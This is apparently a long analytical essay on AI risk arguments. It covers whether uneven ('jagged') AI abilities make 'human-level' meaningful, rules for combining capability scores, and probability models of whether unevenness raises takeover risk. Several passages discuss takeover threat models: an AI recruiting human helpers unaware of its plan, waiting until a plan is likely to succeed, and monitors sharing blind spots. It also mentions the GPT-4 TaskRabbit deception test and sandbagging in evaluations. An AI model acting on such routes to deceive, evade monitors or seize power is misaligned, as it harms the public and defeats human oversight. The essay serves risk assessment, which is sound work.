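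Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as evidence that AI is a normal technology. They noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. By the same reasoning, they should become less confident if one general agent could do most jobs with little adaptation, or if firms that dropped human oversight did better than firms that kept it. Slow economic change is weaker evidence about catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they respond to a writer who agrees that the economic evidence so far fits a normal technology, but who fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many areas and wants to restrict what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

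Luuk calls for tests of his predictions on real AI agents, in fields where feedback arrives at different speeds. If more capable agents kept getting past separate approvals and hardware keys about as easily as they get past passwords, T4a would look much more plausible. If they broke into weakly protected systems but not well-protected ones, that would support his view that a system's design matters more than the attacker's intelligence. That result would have little bearing on gradual disempowerment, in which the people who control access hand it over.

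## Whether uneven abilities make "human-level" incoherent

Karnofsky's argument about large populations requires AI at roughly human level, and the existential version of gradual disempowerment seems to need AI systems that together come close to that level. Both assume that we can tell whether an AI's abilities are ahead of a person's. That is hard when an AI can answer questions written for PhD students but struggles to count how often two lines cross. If "human-level" has no definite meaning for such a system, a risk argument that uses the term in its capability premise starts from an unclear claim.

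### The jagged frontier

Researchers call an AI's abilities "jagged" when they are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that seem similarly hard to people. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. On 18 realistic consulting tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results that were more than 40% higher in quality. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

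This experiment suggests that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, and that even professionals can misjudge the difference. But it measured people working with an AI, so it doesn't show what the AI can do alone. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure.

Even a single ability may not have a single score. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, or a model became less accurate when it used more computation for reasoning.

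### Why the unevenness may last

Many people expect the gaps to close soon. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons why they might not.

AI abilities are uneven partly because some answers are much easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has produced rapid progress in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the results. Nobody has a comparable way to reward good business strategy, since it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked.

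Another is context. A programmer can paste code into a model's input, but one of Toner's colleagues manages grants through several awkward university websites, with guidance that is sometimes out of date. She has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. The work doesn't require exceptional intellect, but very little of what she needs to know is in a document an AI could read.

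Opponents also matter. A scientist's AI assistant has nobody trying to trick it, but an AI that reads the open web may come across instructions an attacker has hidden there, and a military AI faces an enemy with strong reason to make it fail.

Toner's last reason is physical work. Some materials science is easy to automate with existing robots, but her husband's chemistry research involves building parts that don't quite work, finding out why and building new ones. An AI that advised him by video call would lack the decades of hands-on experience that made an older colleague's advice useful.

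The contrary view is that AI will eventually automate AI research and the automated researchers will then fix whatever AI is still bad at. Toner doesn't dismiss this, and she accepts that AI may in the long run surpass people at most or all things. But if easily checked abilities improve first, as Cunningham and colleagues' account suggests they might, automated research could make AI's abilities more uneven for a while before making them more even.

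Individual gaps do close. The models in Toner's example, which failed to count line crossings, were already a year old when she spoke. But a frontier can stay jagged while every part of it advances, because new gaps appear at the edge of what AI can do. Her reasons support the prediction that some gaps will last, but they don't show that any particular gap will.

### Ranking systems with many abilities

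Suppose we score systems X and Y on n abilities, and write x_i and y_i for their scores on ability i. Without further assumptions, we can say that X ranks at least as high as Y only if

x_i ≥ y_i for every ability i.

If system X is ahead of system Y on one ability and behind on another, neither ranks above the other, and they aren't equal either. When there are many abilities, this can easily be true of most pairs of systems. If all the scores were random and independent, the chance that one of two systems was ahead on all of ten abilities would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

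People who are strong in one broad mental ability tend to be strong in the others, so a single IQ score is a reasonable summary of a person's test results. Something similar may be true of AI systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of several systems, and finds profiles with broadly the same shape but different overall levels. Language, social cognition and knowledge of facts are among the strongest capabilities, and planning is among the weakest. If two systems' profiles have the same shape, the system with the higher overall level will be better at nearly everything, so we can rank them.

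AI systems are hard to compare with people because the two have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. A person who can solve Olympiad mathematics problems can almost certainly learn their way around a new office, but we can't infer the same about an AI that solves them. "Human-level" is therefore harder to make sense of than "better than last year's model".

To give every system a single level, we need a rule for combining its scores. One family of rules is the generalised mean, which Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies to AI:

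M_p = ((x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

The number p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, in which a high score fully offsets a low one. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, whatever the others are.

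Suppose system A scores 1.0 in five domains and 0.2 in five others, and system B scores 0.5 in all ten.

| Combining rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A is ahead on the arithmetic mean and B on the other three. The order reverses at a p of about 0.35, and we can't determine from the two systems which side of that value to choose. Calling A "more intelligent overall" therefore means choosing a rule, though we may not notice that we are doing so.

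### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, uses the arithmetic mean. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that draws on more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points, and an AI that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100%.

| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
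|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so none of these rules ranks it lower, although the two models tie at zero under the minimum. How close GPT-5 is to a well-educated adult depends heavily on the rule. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and puts GPT-5 24% of the way to AGI rather than more than halfway.

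The lower score looks more realistic in one respect. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a person who couldn't form new memories would find most jobs impossible, however good they were at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about a hypothetical AI that scores 90% in total but can't store memories. They warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

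But Fourati's result depends on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would give about 39%. The 24% also depends partly on this choice, because it averages over rules that are very sensitive to the lowest score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 54%. It is hard to believe that one modest improvement would bring a system that much closer to general intelligence.

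The same choice comes up inside each domain. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of scores for deduction, induction, planning and other skills, one of which was zero. With a geometric mean, Fourati gets 19% or 5% for this domain instead of 70%, depending on how he weights the skills.

He also argues that 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence. Scores on the test have also risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% by February 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so neither 57% nor 24% measures how close today's best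 systems are.

By every rule, a system reaches 100% when it has full marks in every domain, so Hendrycks and colleagues have a clear threshold for AGI even if the distance to it isn't well defined. This is partly because their domain scores can't go above 10. An AI that knew a thousand times as many facts as any professor would get no extra credit, and couldn't use its knowledge to make up for poor memory once it was close to the threshold.

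It is less clear that missing faculties should count so heavily in a risk argument. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when an AI uses one strength to hide a weakness, such as by keeping a huge amount of text in its working memory because it can't store long-term memories. They expect this to fail for work that needs days or weeks of context. But if the workaround is good enough for a dangerous task, the AI is dangerous even without the faculty that a psychologist would test. A company whose server is hacked suffers the same harm whether the attacker remembered the password or looked it up in its notes.

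### Levels and the word "most"

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different approach, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Their definitions, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), separate performance, which is how an AI compares with people on a given task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. A general system's level depends on how well it does across most tasks, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

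| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo as "Virtuoso" but narrow, and the language models of around 2024 as no higher than "Emerging AGI". They count only tasks that people value in the real world. They don't require an AI to have a body to count as general, although physical abilities would make it more general.

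This is a considerable improvement on an unexplained "human-level" because it specifies which people the AI is compared with. But "most" is still a rule for combining scores. System A from the earlier example scores 1.0 in exactly five of its ten domains. If "most" means at least five, A's level is 1.0, twice B's. If it means at least six, A's level falls to 0.2, below B's. The rule also leaves out performance on the remaining tasks, so two "Competent" systems might have very different weaknesses.

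Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they propose five levels of generality instead, which is surely more accurate. But using two graded scales still leaves a smaller version of the ranking problem, because one system may have broader abilities and another deeper ones.

Genewein and colleagues use the "Competent" level, meaning median human performance on most cognitive tasks, as their working definition of AGI. They point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. An AI that had just reached "human level" by this definition would therefore have very different abilities from an ordinary person. Picturing Karnofsky's population of AIs as a crowd of remote workers could be misleading for the same reason, since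 he defines the population by the tasks its members can do and doesn't rule out that they do some of them far better than people.

### Which tasks and which people

Angshul Majumdar takes the objection further in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) and considers "human-level intelligence" unfit for a theoretical definition. Majumdar gives two reasons. The first is that the phrase has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. The second is that humans are far from general. They routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and do well at conversation because they have spent their lives in an environment that prepared them for it.

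Majumdar proposes that every claim about AGI should specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and how much time, computation and other resources the system may use. One of his theorems covers claims that leave out how often each task comes up. For a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all possible weightings is its score on its worst task. This is because an average can't be lower than the worst score in it, and it equals the worst score when that task gets all the weight.

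In the example, the lowest average that any weighting can give is 0.2 for system A and 0.5 for system B. If w is the share of the weight on A's five strong domains, A's average is 0.2 + 0.8w, which is higher than B's whenever w is above 0.375. A software company and a hospital could therefore both use an arithmetic mean, weight the domains differently, and rank the two systems in opposite orders, and both could be right about which one to buy.

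Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but his proof shows something weaker. If a definition allows an AI to fail 5% of the time, he has to move more than 5% of the weight onto tasks it fails. Allowing more failures therefore makes the definition less sensitive to such changes. He also argues that no computable procedure can always determine whether a system is AGI. But the same is true of many useful properties of computer programs, such as whether a program will ever stop running, and those properties are still meaningful.

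He concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone supplies these details. That is a strong argument for better definitions, but it doesn't show that no definition could work.

Genewein and colleagues discuss the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that specifies how much each task counts. It averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle define, with more weight on simpler tasks. They use it for general guidance and don't try to calculate it. A task's simplicity has no obvious connection with its usefulness for seizing power, which shows that a precise measure can still be the wrong one for a given purpose.

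The choice of people to compare an AI with needs similar care. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review that found many faults in past comparisons, including small or convenience samples of people and tests in which the people and the AI answered different questions. The paper proposes 18 scales on which each level represents a proportion of the human population. Almost everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in B^5 succeeds at level 5, where B is a number derived from human test results. If B were 10, that would be about one person in 100,000. These scales replace the "average person" or "expert" with the whole range of human performance, but they give an AI a separate level on each scale instead of a single overall level.

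*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions it considers, only those based on task performance supported the claim. The claim failed under definitions based on levels, psychological tests, and how efficiently a system learns new skills. For economic definitions, the evidence about AI replacing workers was missing. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and calls for independent checks, so the details are uncertain. But people looking at the same test results can clearly disagree about whether AGI has arrived without any of them being wrong about the AI, because they may define AGI differently.

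### Incoherent, vague or coherent

On the harshest view, "human-level" is incoherent because it places AI on a scale that doesn't exist. This would defeat any risk argument whose capability premise mentions only a level, as well as the reassurance that AI is safe because it hasn't reached human level yet. Carlsmith's argument would survive because he compares AI with people only at selected tasks that confer power. Arguments based on Sotala's crucial capabilities or on transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, would also survive. The argument from gradual disempowerment would too, as long as its defenders compare AI with workers one job at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI isn't a milestone would become easier to defend.

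Uneven abilities don't make "human-level" incoherent. Most pairs of decathletes can't be ranked by comparing their results event by event, so organisers use a points table. A different table might produce a different winner, but the idea of a winner still makes sense. Some cases of "human-level" don't even need a points table, since an AI that matches people at everything on an agreed list has reached their level by any sensible rule.

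A milder verdict is that the term is vague but usable, like "bald". A pocket calculator is clearly not human-level, and an AI that could do any remote job as well as the people who do it now clearly would be, at least for remote work. Karnofsky's argument still works if the term is vague, because he describes a clear case. Arguments that depend on a borderline case fail, such as inferring that a particular 2026 model is dangerous because it is AGI, or that it isn't dangerous because it isn't AGI.

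This seems a fair description of how people use the term, but it understates the difficulty. We can usually tell which of two balding men has less hair, but we may be unable to tell which of two jagged systems is closer to human level, so "nearly human-level" can be as unclear as "human-level". If Toner is right, the borderline period could also last many years, and those may be the years when people most need to know how dangerous AI is.

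The evidence best supports the view that "human-level" is coherent once a writer has specified the tasks, the people, the conditions and, where some scores fall short, the rule for combining them. Every position discussed so far can remain tenable on this view, but the different versions of "human-level" become separate premises. One writer may mean an AI that passes the tests in *A Definition of AGI*, and another an economy in which machines do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Evidence that the first is close doesn't show that the second is, and anyone who switches between them mid-argument makes the mistake that Müller and Cannon attributed to defenders of the orthogonality thesis.

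Step 4 of a risk argument provides a non-arbitrary way to choose the tasks. If an AI has to hack, persuade and plan to prevail, those are the tasks that matter, and it should be compared with the people who would oppose it, not the median adult. The AI's plan also determines how to combine its abilities. If it needs all three, its weakest one limits it, and if any one would be enough, its strongest one counts. Once a writer has specified the tasks, the comparison group and the combining rule, the term "human-level" adds nothing. Whether unevenness makes a catastrophe more or less likely is a separate question.

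### Why superintelligence avoids the problem

The ranking problem mostly doesn't arise for superintelligence. An AI that is better than people in every domain ranks above them by the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and any other sensible rule. Majumdar's point about weights doesn't matter either, because when the AI is better at every task, changing how often each task comes up can't change the ranking. This holds even if the AI's abilities are extremely uneven, for example if it is ten times better than people at writing and a million times better at mathematics.

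Genewein and colleagues note that human performance changes as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work. Genewein and colleagues therefore set a fixed standard. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

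The disadvantage is that AI doesn't achieve superiority in every domain until it surpasses people in the last one. Suppose AI overtakes people in one of ten domains each year, starting with hacking and ending with laboratory chemistry. It would count as superintelligent only in the tenth year, but it might be able to win a conflict in the fourth. Toner's reasons for lasting unevenness imply a longer wait, because an AI that had surpassed everyone at strategy and persuasion would still not qualify if it couldn't do her husband's experiments.

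Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for a few exceptions. This lets an AI qualify as superintelligent sooner, but raises the question of which exceptions are acceptable. An AI that surpassed people at everything except cooking would be superintelligent for any practical purpose, but one whose only exception was long-term planning might never manage to carry out a takeover.

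## Whether uneven abilities raise or lower the risk

Uneven abilities might protect people from an AI whose one weakness was long-term planning, but not from one that was superhuman only at designing viruses, which could still help someone kill millions.

People who forecast AI risk disagree about whether uneven abilities usually raise or lower it. Some think they lower it, because a system with serious weaknesses will probably fail at something a catastrophe requires. Others think one superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, might be enough, and that uneven progress would produce it sooner. The answer depends on whether a catastrophe requires several abilities together or any one of them. Nobody knows which is true, and there is no reliable list of the abilities.

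### All of them or any one

Suppose four abilities matter: hacking, persuasion, planning and laboratory work. An even system has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each. An uneven system has chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which also average 0.6. Assume for now that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another.

If a catastrophe requires all four, we multiply the chances. The even system then has a 0.6^4, or about 0.13, chance of success, and the uneven one has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.04, chance. If any one is enough, a system fails only by failing at all four. The even system's chance of success is then 1 − 0.4^4, or about 0.974, and the uneven system's is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.996.

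| Successes required | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| At least three | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| At least two | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| At least one | 0.974 | 0.996 |

The two extreme rows follow a general rule, which is easiest to see with two abilities. Let their average be m, with one above it by d and the other below it by d. The chance of succeeding at both is

(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²,

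and the chance of succeeding at one or more is

1 − (1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = 1 − (1 − m)² + d².

Unevenness (d) lowers the chance of succeeding with both abilities and raises the chance of succeeding with at least one by the same amount. With more abilities, the same reasoning applies to any pair, so for a fixed average, a system with equal abilities has the highest chance of succeeding with all of them and the lowest chance of succeeding with at least one.

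The size of the effect varies. In the example, unevenness cuts the chance of succeeding at all four by more than two thirds but adds only two percentage points to the chance of succeeding at at least one, because the even system was already very likely to do so. The increase is larger for weaker systems. If the average chance of success is 25%, an even system has about a 68% chance of succeeding at one or more, while a system that is certain to succeed at one and fail at the rest has a 100% chance.

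Economists have a similar idea in "weak-link" models, where one bad part can ruin a complex product however good the other parts are. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces these models to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the defective gasket that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Some economists use such models to argue that the tasks AI does badly will limit how much it raises productivity, which is the "all four" case applied to growth.

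Most accounts of catastrophe fall between the two extremes, because they involve several possible routes that each need several abilities. Suppose there are two routes, each of which needs two of the four abilities. The even system has a 0.36 chance on each route and a 59% chance of succeeding on at least one. If the uneven system's two strongest abilities belong to the same route, its chance is 82%. If they belong to different routes, with 0.9 and 0.5 on one and 0.9 and 0.1 on the other, its chance is 50%. The average and the amount of unevenness are the same in both cases, so whether the uneven system is more dangerous than the even one also depends on which abilities are strong and which others they combine with.

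Misuse comes closer to requiring only one dangerous ability, since a person can supply most of what the AI lacks. Transformer expects the first societal-scale risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. A takeover by the AI itself comes closer to requiring all the relevant abilities. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying all the factors in a risk by default, because a zero for any factor makes the total zero. They want multiplication justified separately for each pathway. An AI with no direct access to the outside world, for example, might still cause harm through people who act on what it tells them.

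### When somebody else fills the gap

Suppose a person does the laboratory work for the uneven system, raising its weakest chance from 0.1 to 0.6. Its chance of succeeding at all four becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.24, nearly twice the even system's 0.13. The same person would not help the even system, whose chance in the laboratory is already 0.6. A more skilled helper would improve both systems' chances, but the uneven one would stay ahead because its other three chances multiply to about 0.41, compared with about 0.22 for the even system. A helper who succeeded only a third of the time would be enough for the uneven system to match the even system's overall chance.

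A weakness therefore protects people only to the extent that an AI can't get the missing ability elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues noted that hired workers are one possible source. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The researchers ran the test themselves, so it is evidence that a model could write such messages in 2023, not that it could manage a workforce. An AI might not need to hire anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people might deliberately release a highly agentic system, in which case its inability to escape would not matter.

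Toner thinks "centaurs", her term for humans and AI working together, may remain important for quite a long time, because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses. She has ordinary work in mind, but a criminal gang could benefit in the same way. Software and other AI systems can also fill gaps, and an AI that is good at making money can buy tools and labour to make up for what it does badly.

Human helpers, however, may go to the police, steal the money or do the job badly. If the helper in the example had a 20% chance of exposing the plan, the uneven system's chance of success would fall from 0.24 to 0.19, still above the even system's. With four such helpers, it would fall to about 0.10, even if one of them did all the useful work. A plan that needs a large staff is therefore much riskier for the AI than one that needs a single technician, unless the staff don't know what they are working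 on.

Some gaps in an AI's abilities are also harder for people to fill than others. A technician can follow a recipe without knowing its purpose, but a strategist who plans a campaign against a government will probably work out what the campaign is for. Human help is also slow, and people can't be copied. If each of a million copies of an AI needed a person to do its physical work, the number of willing people would limit the operation, however many chips were available. The argument that uneven abilities lower the risk is therefore most convincing when the AI is weak at planning, deception or large-scale physical work, and least convincing when it lacks a routine skill that it could hire people to provide.

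### Independence and the fixed average

The calculations so far hold only if successes are independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, all four chances might depend on how alert the defenders are. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds at any task also succeeds at every task that is easier for it. Its chance of succeeding at all four is its chance at the hardest, and its chance of succeeding at one or more is its chance at the easiest. The even system has a 0.6 chance of each, while the uneven one has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at all four and a 0.9 chance of succeeding at one or more.

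The general rule still holds, and the effect is even larger, but the conclusion about helpers no longer follows. After a helper has raised the laboratory work to 0.6, the uneven system's weakest ability is planning, at 0.5, so it is still behind the even system. Filling the gap still makes the uneven system much more dangerous, but whether it overtakes the even one depends on how closely the successes are linked.

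The similar capability profiles described earlier suggest that abilities are also linked across models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats language models like people taking a set of mental tests. Across eight benchmarks, every pair of scores was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among 19 models tested on the same five benchmarks, a single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in human tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the general factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

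This pattern arises partly because newer models are better at nearly everything and companies train on overlapping data, and it may be weakening. Among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning, the general factor's share fell to 64% on four benchmarks, from a peak of 92%. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional. The benchmarks also mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they can't show whether a model that is good at mathematics will be good at running a conspiracy.

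These correlations make it less useful to compare two systems with the same average ability. Developers usually replace a model with one that is better at most things, by slightly different amounts, and rarely choose between an even system and an uneven one with the same average. Suppose the even system improves at hacking from 0.6 to 0.9 and stays the same at everything else. It is now more uneven, but its chance of succeeding at all four rises from 0.13 to 0.19, and its chance of succeeding at one or more rises from 0.974 to 0.994. If it had become more uneven by getting worse at something, both chances would have fallen. A more jagged system can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on what changed, even if we know exactly which abilities a catastrophe requires.

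The average will probably keep rising too. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range. If so, a weakness delays the danger without removing it. Suppose all four abilities would reach a dangerous level in year 8 if progress were even, and in years 4, 6, 10 and 12 if it were uneven. With uneven progress, the danger would start four years earlier if one ability is enough, and four years later if all four are necessary. In the second case, people would have eight years between the first dangerous ability and the last.

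### Early failures and false comfort

Those eight years are useful only if people notice what is happening. An uneven AI might help by failing in revealing ways. Suppose a plan uses the four abilities in order, from strongest to weakest. The uneven system has a 77% chance of getting through the first two stages and then failing, compared with 23% for the even system. An AI that breaks into a company's computers and talks its staff into sending money, but then can't use the money sensibly, gives everyone a clear warning while doing relatively little harm.

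Toner describes a harmless case in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, but it showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, and sold metal objects at a loss. It also told someone that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. People worried about AIs earning money on their own could learn from this case which skills to watch.

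The same failures could also reassure people too much. Someone who watched an AI lose money on metal cubes might doubt that it could be dangerous at something else. If one ability is enough for a catastrophe, evaluators may be reassured by low scores on abilities that turn out not to matter. If a catastrophe requires several abilities together, a weakness that nobody is measuring may be preventing one, and nobody would notice when a new model no longer had that weakness.

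A weakness can even disappear without a new model. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. A model might also gain abilities by using tools that didn't exist when it was tested. Shevlane and colleagues warn that too much faith in evaluations could lead companies to release risky models under a "false sense of security".

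Tests can miss uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. The report also discusses "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, so a low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability being tested.

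Early failures are a better warning about some AIs than others. An AI with strategic awareness and good judgement of its own abilities would wait if its plan was likely to fail. The AIs most likely to give a public warning are those that can act on a plan but are bad at estimating their chances. Self-assessment may improve earlier or later than other abilities, and if it improves early, people may see few failed attempts before a serious one.

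### Whether defences arrive first

Unevenness also affects the order in which offensive and defensive abilities arrive. If AI became good at attack and defence in the same year, defenders might keep up. If the offensive ability came two years earlier, people would be exposed for two years, and if the defensive ability came two years earlier, they would have that time to prepare.

A head start for defenders in one field doesn't make up for a head start for attackers in another. If AI has an independent 50% chance of helping attackers before defenders in each of three fields, such as biology, hacking and persuasion, the chance that attackers get a head start in at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. An attacker who needs only one opening therefore benefits even if AI favours defenders as often as attackers.

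Toner thinks jagged progress raises the stakes for anyone who hopes to use good AI against bad AI. If all abilities improved together, it might make sense to wait for better AI before investing heavily in biodefence, cyberdefence or automated safety research. If progress is jagged, she argues, people should push these fields forward now so that they end up ahead of other uses of AI. This is good advice if effort can change which abilities arrive first. That seems likely where the obstacle is money or data, and less likely where it is the time that experiments take.

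How long the exposure lasts also depends on institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki compare τ_AI, the time between important new capabilities reaching use, with τ_response, the time people need to assess them and respond adequately. If τ_AI < τ_response, new capabilities arrive faster than people can deal with them one by one. Existing restrictions may still protect people if they already cover the new behaviour. For instance, requiring two people to approve every large payment works against many kinds of fraud that nobody has invented yet.

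AI systems that monitor other AI systems could provide a more general defence. Toner sees the persistence of centaurs as a good sign for this approach, which tries to constrain powerful AI without assuming it is trustworthy. A monitor doesn't have to match the system it watches at everything if it is good at spotting dangerous behaviour and people can make up for its weaknesses. But a monitor and a monitored system from the same developer may have the same blind spots. Safety research as a whole could also lag behind, because its results are hard to check. A computer can confirm within seconds that an attack on a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a method for keeping an AI honest still works on a more capable one.

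## The capabilities takeover scenarios depend on, and what current systems show

Those calculations used invented probabilities of success. Researchers have tested real systems on long projects, hacking, persuasion and laboratory biology, though usually one ability at a time and under conditions that differ from a real conflict.

Some of the most alarmed researchers still attribute the ability to take over to AI systems that don't exist yet. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expects AI to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" after a feedback loop of improving itself. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very many people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls that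 timetable an outlier, even among people who worry about such disasters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides part of the evidence for a feedback loop, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a takeover by an autonomous AI would combine capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence with weak safeguards. They add that each step toward catastrophe needs its own evidence. A very good hacking result, for instance, is little evidence that an AI could keep itself running afterwards.

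### Long autonomous work

To earn money, rent servers and recruit allies, an AI has to keep a project going for weeks or months, with each stage depending on the one before. Most takeover scenarios require this ability in the preparation for step 4, where the AI has to prevail.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

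METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

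h measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of length h, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

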